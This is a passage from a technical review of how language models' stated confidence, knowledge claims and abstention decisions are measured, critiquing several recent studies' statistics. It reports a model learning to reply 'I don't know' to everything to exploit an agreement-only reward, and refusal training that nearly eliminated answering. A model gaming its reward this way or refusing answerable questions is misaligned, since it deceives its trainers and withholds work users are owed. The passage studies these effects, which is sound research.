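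Most of that is due to chance. If we shuffle the confidence ratings among the answers at random, so that they carry no information, the measure still averages 9.1%, because small samples nearly always contain accidental patterns. Subtracting this average leaves about 4%. Cacioli makes the same correction, using 2,000 shuffles.

In the study, four open models each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. The study uses token confidence, sorted into eight bins. The table shows the results at a temperature of 1.

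| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 30.0% | 0.847 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 58.4% | 26.3% | 0.833 | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 56.0% | 20.6% | 0.792 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 62.7% | 15.1% | 0.760 | 10.8% |

The paper describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both question sets, but by its own figures Mistral's was lower on Natural Questions.

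The measure also varied widely between subjects for the same model. Gemma's confidence removed 27.5% of the uncertainty on pop culture questions but only 7.9% on science and technology, the weakest subject for all four models. Temperature mattered less. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the measure changed by less than 3 percentage points for three of the models, although their accuracy fell, and by about 10 points for the base version of Llama.

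Cacioli tested the practical value of informative confidence by keeping only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose by 26 points for the base version of Llama, 24 for the instruct version and 17 for Gemma. Gemma still reached a higher accuracy than the base Llama, 80% against 74%, because it started much higher.

These results differ substantially from those in earlier versions of the paper. The first version used the meta-d′ ratio, and replacing it reversed the comparison between models. The July 2026 version used the corrected grader described earlier, and Mistral's confidence dropped from most informative to third. Cacioli had reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which more accurate models had less informative confidence. After the correction, the rank correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.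 With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or stronger would arise by chance one time in six.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues still cite superseded results from an earlier version as evidence that AUROC and the meta-d′ ratio rank models in opposite orders. They conclude that users should prefer models with a high ratio. In the current version, the information measure ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC on both question sets.

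Given that agreement, AUROC is enough for most studies of factual questions, and it is easier to explain. The new measure divides by the uncertainty in the grades, which depends only on accuracy and changes little as accuracy goes from 48% to 63%. Unlike the meta-d′ ratio, it doesn't divide by a model's ability to do the task, so it can't show whether a model monitors itself well relative to its ability.

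### Which score to use

A study that uses short factual questions in separate calls should report at least the accuracy, the mean confidence, the AUROC with an interval, and the accuracy at each common confidence value. The other scores are useful for narrower questions.

| Question | Score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model over- or underconfident overall? | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Errors in opposite directions cancel |
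| When it reports 90, how often is it right? | Accuracy at each common value, or ECE as a single figure | ECE depends on the bins, and a constant report can score perfectly |
| How good are the numbers as forecasts? | Brier score | Compare it with the score for always reporting the model's accuracy |
| Are correct answers given higher confidence than wrong ones? | AUROC | Ties can hide differences, and on two-choice tasks it rises with ability |
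| What is gained by dropping doubtful answers? | Accuracy on the most confident half | The result also depends on the starting accuracy |
| On a two-choice task, how well does confidence use the evidence behind the answer? | Meta-d′ / d′ | It takes thousands of trials and is unstable when d′ is low |
| On open questions, how much uncertainty about correctness does confidence remove? | Normalised metacognitive information | Subtract the average for shuffled confidence |

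## Scoring disagreement between the reports

A model's claims to know and its stated confidence can get the same score for separating right answers from wrong ones moderately well, yet contradict each other on a large share of the questions. To find out whether they do, the experimenter has to combine three results for each question: whether the answer was correct, whether the model claimed to know it, and whether its confidence was high or low.

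### The eight-cell table

This invented case has 200 questions and counts a confidence of 70 or more as high.

| Claim and confidence | Correct | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, high | 80 | 30 | 110 | 73% |
| Yes, low | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| No, high | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| No, low | 10 | 20 | 30 | 33% |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60% |

The model claimed to know 75% of the answers it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.67. It gave high confidence to 83% of its right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.65. The two reports conflict on 60 of the 200 questions, or 30%, even though their d′ scores are nearly equal.

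Conflicts between the two reports help predict accuracy. The model was right on 73% of the questions where both reports were positive, 50% of those where they conflicted and 33% of those where both were negative. The claim alone would give only two groups, with accuracies of 69% and 43%. A system with both reports could show the answers in the top group, check those in the middle group and withhold the rest. With 200 questions, the 23-point difference between the top and middle groups is clear (give or take 15 points), but the 17-point difference between the middle and bottom groups could be due to chance.

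The table also shows that the claims in this example don't follow a fixed confidence threshold, since no single threshold could fill both conflict rows. If the model said yes whenever its confidence was above 80, it would never combine a yes with low confidence, and if the threshold were 60, it would never combine a no with high confidence. Something other than stated confidence must therefore affect the claims, even if it is only random variation between calls.

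### Correcting agreement for chance

The reports agree on 70% of the questions, but two reports that are usually positive will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The model claimed to know the answer to 65% of the questions and gave high confidence on 75%. If the two reports were unrelated, both would be positive on 0.65 × 0.75 of the questions and both negative on 0.35 × 0.25, so they would agree on 57.5% by chance.

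kappa = (0.70 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.29

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The 95% margin here is about ±0.15.

Some agreement should arise because both reports track correctness. To see how much of the agreement this explains, the experimenter can calculate kappa separately for right and wrong answers. In the example, it is 0.25 in both groups, slightly below the overall kappa. If the reports were related only through correctness, they would agree on 60% of the questions and the overall kappa would be 0.06.

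So something else moves both reports in the same direction. It may be a shortcut, such as how familiar the topic looks, or real knowledge that the grades are too coarse to capture. A model with a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and a 30% chance of answering another correctly may get both right, but good reports would still both be more positive about the first.

### The cut-off and the noise

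The model's claim to know is a yes or no, but the experimenter chooses the cut-off for high confidence, and that choice can change the result considerably. Suppose that raising the cut-off from 70 to 80 moves 20 questions from high to low confidence, and the model had claimed not to know the answers to 15 of them. With the same replies from the model, agreement rises from 70% to 75%, and kappa from 0.29 to 0.45.

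The measured disagreement depends on the confidence cut-off, so trying several cut-offs and reporting only the most striking result would be misleading. One defensible cut-off is 50, because above it the model rates its answer as more likely right than wrong. Another is the value at which the model reports high confidence as often as it claims to know the answer, chosen on a pilot set. This second cut-off removes disagreement that arises only because one report is positive more often than the other.

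The experimenter can also avoid choosing a cut-off by calculating how well confidence predicts the claim to know. This is an AUROC with the claims in place of the grades.

Random variation also produces disagreement. Suppose that when the experimenter repeats the calls, the claim changes on 10% of the questions and confidence crosses the cut-off on 12%. That variation would make the reports conflict on about 11% of questions even if they otherwise always agreed. A disagreement rate of 30% is therefore hard to interpret until the experimenter has measured how often each report changes between repeats. If sampling is off and the replies never change, the experimenter can use the alternative wordings as repeats.

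Differences between scores are noisier than the scores. In the example, the two d′ values differ by 0.02, with a margin of error of about ±0.46, so the data rule out only a very large difference in sensitivity between the reports. The bootstrap for comparing two models also works for comparing two reports.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

A model's reports can also disagree with what it does. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026). The design follows experiments in which a rodent judges a mixture of odours, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial.

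Kumaran used a separate call for each step. The model first chose an answer to a multiple-choice question. In another call, it received the question and its answer and picked one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", for how likely the answer was to be correct. In a variant of this call, it gave a whole number from 0 to 100 instead. In a final call, the model received the question and its answer and chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The confidence query didn't mention this choice, so the model couldn't adjust its confidence to fit the choice.

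For each kind of confidence, Kumaran then calculated a gap:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

AUROC(abstention) measures how well low confidence predicts that the model will abstain, and AUROC(correctness) measures how well high confidence predicts that its answer is right. The gap is the first minus the second, so a positive gap means that confidence predicts abstention better than correctness. The table shows the gaps for four models running without written reasoning. Token confidence is the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled on separate questions.

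| Questions | Model | Verbal classes | Number from 0 to 100 | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, four options | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
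| | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gap for verbal classes was positive in all eight cases, from +0.05 to +0.26, although the interval for Qwen on MMLU-Pro includes zero. The gap for numbers was positive in six cases. One of the two exceptions, Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, is uninformative because the model gave a confidence of 100 in over 98% of its valid replies. The paper describes the gap for token confidence as near zero or negative in seven of the eight cases, but its figures support this in only six, because Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had clearly positive gaps on SimpleQA.

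The result held without the abstention prompt's warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Removing the warning lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35% but raised its gap for verbal classes from +0.12 to +0.18. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions, including free-form ones, and showed them their own reasoning in the later calls. The gap for verbal classes was positive in 15 of the 16 cases, with a median of +0.16.

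Stated confidence has a larger gap than token confidence between its scores for predicting abstention and correctness, mainly because it predicts correctness less well. Averaged over the eight cases in the table, stated confidence (the verbal classes) predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.71 for token confidence. The two predicted abstention about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73.

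### What a threshold alone would produce

A simple alternative explanation for a positive gap is that stated confidence is an honest estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a threshold. The earlier experiments by Kumaran and colleagues support this kind of explanation. Gemma 3 abstained less often when they altered its internal activity to raise its confidence, and more often when they lowered it.

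Under this account, a gap can appear even when a model's confidence is only an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, and reports exactly those numbers. Its confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. If it abstains on every question to which it gave 30%, its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. The gap is +0.19, larger than most in the table.

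Kumaran recognises this problem and tests the rival account with a residual analysis, which has three steps.

1. Fit a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token confidence, which stands in for the model's evidence about correctness.
2. Subtract the prediction from the stated confidence on each question. The remainder, or residual, shows how much more or less confident the model was than its token confidence would suggest.
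3. Calculate how well the residual predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness.

Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If it also includes a separate readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

The results fit the second pattern. The part of verbal confidence that token confidence couldn't explain predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, where 0.5 is chance). In the reverse analysis, the part of token confidence that verbal classes couldn't explain still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). The strength of the effect varied a lot. On SimpleQA, the verbal residual predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 for Gemma 4 but only 0.54 for GPT-4o, so token confidence accounted for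 nearly all of the link between GPT-4o's verbal confidence and its decisions there.

Token confidence is an imperfect proxy for the model's evidence, but it probably didn't miss much of the evidence behind the stated confidence. If it had, the residual should have predicted correctness better than chance, and it generally didn't.

The weakness is in the rival account's prediction, because noise in an estimate predicts nothing only if it doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the evidence gives a model a 60% chance of being right on every question, but it overestimates that chance by 20 points on familiar topics and underestimates it by 20 points on unfamiliar ones, although familiarity makes no difference to accuracy. It reports 80% or 40%, and abstains below 50%. The residual is then +20 or −20, which predicts abstention perfectly but doesn't predict correctness. This happens without any separate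 readiness to commit, because the model is simply acting on a mistaken estimate of its own accuracy.

The model states its confidence and decides whether to commit in separate calls, so a random fluctuation in the confidence call can't affect the decision. Whatever the residual measures must therefore influence both. This is good evidence that stated confidence and the decision to commit share a component that doesn't track correctness. The experiment can't show whether that component is a tendency to stand by answers or a consistent error in judging them. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding how far to trust a confidence of 90, because either way part of the number carries no information about whether the answer is right.

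Kumaran also looked for the shared part inside Gemma 4. A linear classifier applied to the model's internal activity just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The directions used for the two predictions were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.01). At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision to abstain appeared only after the model had answered.

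The contrast between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising than it looks, since the model computes the decision from nearly the same text, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. The follow-up intervention is stronger evidence. Kumaran isolated the part of the verbal-confidence direction that was unrelated to token confidence. Pushing Gemma 4's activity along this part towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

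An experimenter with the three standard queries can calculate the same kind of gap with the knowledge claim in place of abstention. In the eight-cell example, high or low confidence predicts the claim with an AUROC of 0.637 and correctness with 0.604, a gap of only +0.03. A much larger gap would show that the reports are more closely related to each other than to correctness. The experimenter would still need to rule out a threshold as the explanation, and the residual analysis can help only where the interface returns token probabilities.

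### Allowing the model to say "I don't know"

Another way to check a knowledge claim is to see whether the model declines to answer when allowed to. Park and colleagues added one instruction to their answer query: "If you don't know the answer, just return 'I don't know'". They treated that reply as a no to the knowledge claim and any other reply as a yes. This method elicits the answer and the claim in a single reply. Comparing its results with the separately elicited claims shows whether the model claims to know the answers to the same questions under both formats.

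The study measured agreement in two ways. "I don't know" agreement is the share of questions on which the model's answer was correct and it didn't decline, or its answer was wrong and it declined. Three-way agreement also requires the separate knowledge claim to match, so a question counts only if the model's answer is correct, it claims to know and it doesn't decline, or if its answer is wrong, it claims not to know and it declines.

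Park and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models to give correct answers and accurate knowledge claims, and took measurements before and after the training. The training never used the "I don't know" instruction.

| Model | "I don't know" agreement, before | After | Three-way agreement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.34% | 64.63% | 31.45% | 45.94% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.88% | 78.07% | 28.87% | 59.71% |
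| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.05% | 66.77% | 34.93% | 55.49% |

The 3B model improved most, from 59.88% to 78.07% on the first measure, and its three-way agreement doubled. This is evidence that training changed more than the model's response to one prompt.

Park and colleagues do not report how often the knowledge claim matched the decision to decline, but it can be calculated from these figures. If three yes/no results on a question all match, they form three matching pairs, and otherwise exactly one pair matches, so the three pairwise agreement rates add up to 1 plus twice the three-way rate. Before training, the 3B model's claims agreed with correctness on 62.70% of questions. If both measures use the same grades, its claims and its decisions to decline agreed on only 1 + 2 × 0.2887 − 0.6270 − 0.5988, or about 35% of questions. After training, the same calculation gives 72%.

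Before training, the 3B model's claims about whether it knew the answer conflicted with its choices to answer or decline on nearly two thirds of the questions. Much of this was probably response bias, since it claimed to know only 18% of the answers but apparently attempted about three quarters of the questions when it could decline. Such a conflict shows that the two formats set different thresholds, but not which format reflects what the model knows.

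Neither measure corrects for chance or bias. Before training, the 3B model was wrong on 64% of questions when it had to answer. If it had always claimed not to know and always declined, its three-way agreement would have been 64%, higher than the trained model's, without distinguishing between questions at all. A fairer report would give the full table of combinations, or at least the result of the best constant strategy.

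Letting a model say "I don't know" also reduces the number of questions it answers correctly. The trained 3B model's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 40.9% when it had this option, so it must have declined or changed its answer to at least a fifth of the questions it got right under the ordinary prompt.

### Keep or withdraw, bet or decline

A model's choice to keep or withdraw an answer can show how confident it is in that answer. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions from six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model had to choose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. The main score is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones.

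Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, withdrawing wrong answers 39.4 percentage points more often than right ones. GPT-5.4 scored +27.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −1.0. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1, by contrast, withdrew at least 91% of its answers in each of the five areas, even though all its answers were correct in four of them. The score is undefined in those four areas because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

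Other high scores depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +93.0 on a task about comparing numbers, with 97.7% accuracy on 88 questions. That means it got two wrong and withdrew both. If it had kept one of them, its score on the task would have fallen to +43, and its average over the five areas would have dropped by 10 points, moving it from first place to fourth.

Cacioli sorts the models into three profiles: those that keep almost everything, those that withdraw almost everything, and those that withdraw selectively. The paper reports that moving the cut-offs between profiles by 5 points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models, although it describes the cut-offs as stable, so the scores are more useful than the profiles.

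The keep-or-withdraw query follows the answer in the same exchange, so the answer may influence the decision. The decision also depends on the penalty the model assigns to an error, which the query does not specify. A model that keeps every answer may be unable to detect its errors, or it may detect them and still give a doubtful answer rather than none. A separate confidence query would help to distinguish these cases. If the model reports lower confidence in the wrong answers it keeps than in the correct ones, it has some information about its errors that its decisions don't reflect.

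The sixth area shows how rewards can create an apparent conflict. Before each question, the model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers well but does not regulate its choices. But a hint earns at most half credit, so answering directly is better whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude averaged 0.91 credits per question, which suggests that its chance of being right was usually above 50%. Its choices before and after answering may therefore come from the same self-assessment under different rewards.

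### MIRROR's five channels

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) extends the comparison to five measures of confidence, called channels. In separate calls about the same question, a model can answer and bet 1 to 10 points on being right, decline to answer, choose between an easier and a harder question, hand the question to a tool or a person, or answer in its own words. For the last channel, hedging and reply length serve as signs of uncertainty. Wang tested 16 models on 5,000 questions across eight areas.

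To measure agreement, MIRROR calculates the rank correlation between every pair of channels and averages the ten results. This needs no cut-off and ignores differences in how readily each channel gives a positive result. But the average can hide the fact that two channels agree closely while the other three don't agree with any other channel. High agreement also doesn't show that the model knows its limits, since five channels that all responded to the length of the question would agree closely too. As with kappa, the experimenter should calculate the agreement separately for right and wrong answers.

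Another problem with the betting channel is that a weak correlation between bets and stated confidence need not mean that the reports conflict. A correct answer wins the points staked and a wrong one loses them, so the expected gain from a bet of w points at probability p is w × (2p − 1). To maximize its expected points, a model should bet 10 whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 1 otherwise. It should therefore make the same bet at 60% confidence as at 95%. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a model does best by stating its actual probability.

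MIRROR also reports a "MIRROR gap", averaging 0.17, which compares a model's accuracy when it bets with its accuracy when it answers freely. Wang interprets the gap as overconfidence, but the formula contains no measure of confidence. Every model was more accurate when betting; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 77% with a bet and 50% without. This shows that the channels differ in which answers the models give or in how those answers are graded. It also breaks the rule that a report and its grade must refer to the same answer, which rules out scoring a bet on one answer against a different answer from another call.

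Wang also tested whether models act on what they know about their strengths. Each of the 597 tasks required skills from two areas, and the main measure was how often a model went ahead in one of its weak areas and got the answer wrong. The rate was 60.0% normally and 60.5% when the prompt included the model's scores from the earlier tests. It fell to 51.4% when the model was also instructed to use those scores, and to 14.3% when an external program selected which parts to take away from the model.

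The first two figures show that supplying the scores alone did not change behaviour. The last figure is less informative because it partly follows from the definition of the measure, which counts only errors the model makes when it goes ahead in a weak area, and the program was designed to stop it from doing so. A better test is how many tasks the whole system completed. When the program passed the difficult parts to a helper that was right about half the time, success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a much smaller improvement.

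To summarise the conflict between knowledge and action, Wang defines a Knowing-Doing Index:

index = MIRROR gap − (1 − failure rate)

Wang reads a negative value as a sign that a model "knows better than it acts". But a model with an average MIRROR gap of 0.17 would have an index of −0.83 if it never failed and +0.17 if it always failed. The models that act best therefore get the worst values. Before using any disagreement score, an experimenter should calculate it for a model whose reports and actions are all correct.

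## Testing whether a good score reflects self-knowledge

A model can score well on these measures without using any information specific to itself. Suppose it answers 200 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and gets 180 of the easy ones and 60 of the hard ones right. It claims to know 90% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard ones, but within each group its claims are unrelated to which answers are correct. Overall, it claims to know 75% of its correct answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.99. That is slightly higher than the d′ of any commercial model that Park and colleagues tested, yet anyone who could tell the easy questions from the hard ones could have made the same claims.

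Difficulty is one of four rival explanations that an experimenter should test before crediting a model with self-knowledge.

| Explanation | How it raises the score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| General difficulty | The model says yes to questions that most models can answer | Score its claims against other models' answers, or among questions of similar difficulty |
| Familiar wording | It says yes when the names and phrases in the question are common in its training | Teach it new facts, with equally familiar wording for facts it does and doesn't learn |
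| Output consistency | It reports how often it would repeat an answer, right or wrong | Compare its reports on right and wrong answers that it always repeats |
| Learned response habits | Training has taught it which replies score well in this format | Change the format and the dataset, and compare its score with that of a constant reply |

### General difficulty

Moran and Whiting tested the first explanation on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each of 20 models the questions and, in a separate call, asked for a yes or no on whether it could answer them correctly without help, such as a source passage or a list of options.

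Their main measure, pairwise calibration, tests whether two models that differ in confidence also differ in performance. For each question, they subtracted model B's claim from model A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and did the same with the grades. They then correlated the two sets of differences using Kendall's tau.

It is easiest to see why this isolates self-knowledge by using covariance, a simpler measure of how two quantities vary together. The covariance between the two sets of differences is

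[cov(claim A, grade A) + cov(claim B, grade B)] − [cov(claim A, grade B) + cov(claim B, grade A)]

The first bracket measures how well each model's claims predict its own results, and the second measures how well they predict the other model's. If both models' claims depend only on how easy the question is, the brackets are about equal and cancel.

The observed correlations were close to zero. Tau averaged 0.037 on SQuAD (general-knowledge questions once the source passages are removed), 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on competition mathematics. Moran and Whiting also calculated what tau would be if each model kept its own match between claims and grades but the models shared no sense of difficulty. They did this by shuffling the questions separately for each model, which removes the second bracket. On every benchmark except competition mathematics, the observed average was well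 below the shuffled one. The models' claims therefore matched other models' results about as well as their own.

The small correlations were still larger than chance would produce, but differences in accuracy can explain that. In an extreme case, model B gets every question wrong and always says it doesn't know the answer, so its grades and claims are all zero. Subtracting them from model A's leaves A's unchanged. Pairwise calibration is then the ordinary correlation between A's claims and grades, which differences in question difficulty alone can produce. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except competition mathematics, where reasoning models had often solved the problem while responding to the confidence query.

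### The shared difficulty factor

Moran and Whiting also looked for a common scale behind the claims. They assumed that each yes or no depends on whether a model's hidden level of confidence is above or below its own threshold. They used the pattern of matching and conflicting replies to estimate the correlation between each pair of models' hidden levels. They then used factor analysis to find how many separate scales would account for all the correlations.

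One factor accounted for 55% of the variation on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models share a sense of which questions are difficult and differ mainly in how readily they answer yes. The evidence is weaker for law, where the first factor accounted for 36% and the second for 31%. Moran and Whiting argue that models with extreme yes rates inflate the second factor, but it is still doubtful that a single scale describes those results.

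The shared scale only moderately predicted which questions the models got right. On SQuAD, a question's position on the confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar factor for performance. After the researchers removed questions on which nearly all models succeeded or failed, or nearly all gave the same claim, the correlation fell to 0.23. Some of this fall is a statistical effect, because removing the extremes of a range usually weakens a correlation. The paper says that the relationship collapses across all benchmarks, but in one condition on competition mathematics, the correlation hardly changed (0.36 before and 0.34 after).

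It is also unclear what the models' shared sense of difficulty is based on. A simple classifier that used only features of the question, such as its length, readability and type, predicted GPT-4o's success on SQuAD with an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. GPT-4o's own claims, averaged over 20 samples, reached 0.73. So its claims weren't just a response to long or complicated questions. They may have reflected how obscure the subject was, which those features don't measure.

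The average claim of all the models did slightly better still, at 0.75. The gap was larger for Claude 3 Haiku, whose own claims scored 0.62 against 0.75 for the average. Moran and Whiting found that the average matched or beat the model's own claims in all seven combinations of model and benchmark they examined. However, averaging reduces random error, so a model could have some private information and its claims could still score below the average. A fairer test is to predict a model's grades from the other models' claims, then add its own claims and see whether the prediction improves on new questions.

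### What a single yes or no can miss

The method counts only differences between yes and no, so it misses differences in confidence when two models give the same reply. For example, a model that is 95% confident and one that is 60% confident may both say yes. When their claims do differ, the model that says no may have a stricter threshold for saying yes rather than less knowledge. Moran and Whiting also took one reply per question with random sampling off, and they acknowledge that this hides how close a model was to giving the other reply. Their results show that such yes-or-no claims contain almost no detectable information specific to the model, but a numerical confidence might contain more.

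Other studies have looked for this information with finer measures. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models predict whether their own and other models' answers were correct. It found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own correctness, with or without training for the task.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity while it read the question or another model's. On the full question sets, the model's own activity generally gave no advantage. But the three main models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier could predict one model's success from signs of another's. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better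 in all nine factual comparisons, but there was no such advantage in mathematics.

On these questions, the other model is right exactly when the target model is wrong, so anything in the other model's activity that predicts its own success will mislead the classifier. The advantage could therefore come from private information in either model. Either way, it suggests that the models' activity contains model-specific information about factual recall, but it doesn't show that the models use this information when asked whether they know an answer.

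A shared sense of difficulty can be useful even if it isn't self-knowledge. In the example of 400 questions, showing only the answers the model claims to know would raise accuracy from 60% to 75%. Moran and Whiting point out that a common difficulty scale is in principle a sensible basis for confidence, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. But a system can't use that scale to choose which of two equally accurate models to ask, because the choice depends on where the models differ.

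An experimenter can test whether model A's confidence tracks general question difficulty by scoring it against the grades for model B's answers, which requires no new prompts. If A's confidence has an AUROC of 0.74 for A's answers and 0.73 for B's, it is probably tracking difficulty. The two models should have similar accuracy, and the experimenter should repeat the comparison with several choices of B.

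### Training for agreement

If training improves a model's claims to know, the model may have gained self-knowledge or only changed how it tends to reply. Park and colleagues developed a training method that rewards the answer and the claim together. They used an evolution strategy because ordinary training adjusts a model after its reply in a single context, whereas their reward depends on replies from two separate calls. In each round, a program makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, asks each copy separately for an answer and a claim to know, and scores the results. It then shifts the original parameters towards the changes that scored best.

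The reward for each question is one point for a correct answer plus one point for a claim that matches the outcome.

| | Claims to know | Claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

The point for correctness is needed because a model rewarded only for agreement can get full marks by replying "I don't know" to every question and claiming to know none of the answers. Its replies all count as wrong, so its claims are all right. When Park and colleagues rewarded only agreement, their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to do this, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. With smaller training steps, accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 35.7%, while d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

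With the joint reward, a model never gains by giving up a correct answer, but it loses nothing by doing so if it claims not to know, because a "no" earns one point whether the answer is right or wrong. In practice, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, to 41.9%, and d′ rose to 0.93. Rewarding correct answers alone raised d′ only to 0.24, so the improvement didn't come just from practice at answering trivia.

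The 3B model's d′ improved even more, from 0.29 to 1.02. The calibration training described earlier nearly eliminated the same model's calibration error but raised its d′ only to 0.41.

Park and colleagues also applied R-Tuning, an existing method that teaches a model to answer what it knows and decline the rest, to the 1.5B model before any instruction training. Average precision, the measure R-Tuning is meant to improve, rose from 14.7% to 92.8%, and raw agreement between claims and outcomes rose from 60.4% to 78.5%. But d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, which taken literally means the model became more likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong than when it was right.

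The negative d′ is probably a result of the model almost always saying no. After the training, it answered only 21.2% of the questions correctly, so saying no every time would have produced 78.8% agreement, slightly more than it achieved. The published accuracy, agreement and d′ are consistent only if the model claimed to know the answer to about 4 questions in 1,000. With so few yeses, the sign of d′ means little. The safer conclusion is that refusal training can improve its own measure, and even raw agreement, while nearly eliminating the variation in claims that a test of self-knowledge needs.

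### Familiar wording and invented facts

A model may say yes because it recognises the words in a question. Psychologists call this the cue-familiarity heuristic. The name of a famous actor can make a question feel answerable even to someone who doesn't know where the actor was born. In ordinary trivia, a model tends to know more facts about the names it recognises, so this shortcut can produce a respectable d′.

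To separate them, Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They trained the 1.5B model on half of the question-and-answer pairs, which raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 51.6%. Its d′ was then 0.20. Next, they trained the model's claims to know, using only TriviaQA questions. Although the model had never practised claims about the invented events, its d′ on them rose to 0.65, while its accuracy barely changed, at 51.1%. Park and colleagues conclude that the training for claims had connected the model's claims to its new knowledge.

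However, raw agreement fell from 53.9% to 49.0%, almost exactly what the model would have scored by always saying no. If all the figures come from the same questions, a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model claimed to know fewer than one answer in 1,000. The result would then depend on a handful of yeses, like the negative d′ after refusal training. The four counts, or an AUROC based on the probability of a yes, would show whether the model could tell which facts it had learned.

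The design also doesn't remove every kind of familiarity. The model trained on half of the pairs and afterwards answered about half of the questions correctly. If the test included the questions it had trained on, it could have scored well by recognising them, without checking whether it could recall the answers. A stricter version could make all the questions equally familiar by training the model on several passages about every invented person but including the birthplace for only half of them. If the model then claimed to know only the birthplaces it had read, familiarity with the names couldn't explain the result.

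Results on other datasets are better evidence that the training taught more than a habit suited to TriviaQA. Without further training, the 1.5B model's d′ also rose on three other sets of factual questions, from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on NQ Open and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. Judging by the published figures, the model gave a reasonable mix of yes and no responses on these sets. The gains were smaller in Chinese, Korean and Spanish (0.14 to 0.21) and on school science questions that require some reasoning (0.14). These results, together with the improvement when models could reply "I don't know", make it unlikely that the training taught only a habit tied to one prompt or dataset.

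General difficulty could still explain all of these results. A model could learn from TriviaQA which facts tend to be obscure, and this would help with trivia from any source. Park and colleagues didn't compare the trained model's claims with other models' results, but they could do so with the models they already have by scoring the trained 3B model's claims against the 7B model's answers.

### Accuracy or consistency?

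A model might also report how consistently it would give the same answer. This is information about the model itself, but it can't distinguish a correct answer from a mistake that the model would make every time.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* measures this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option, and its output consistency as how concentrated its probabilities are. For M options,

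consistency = 1 − H / log M

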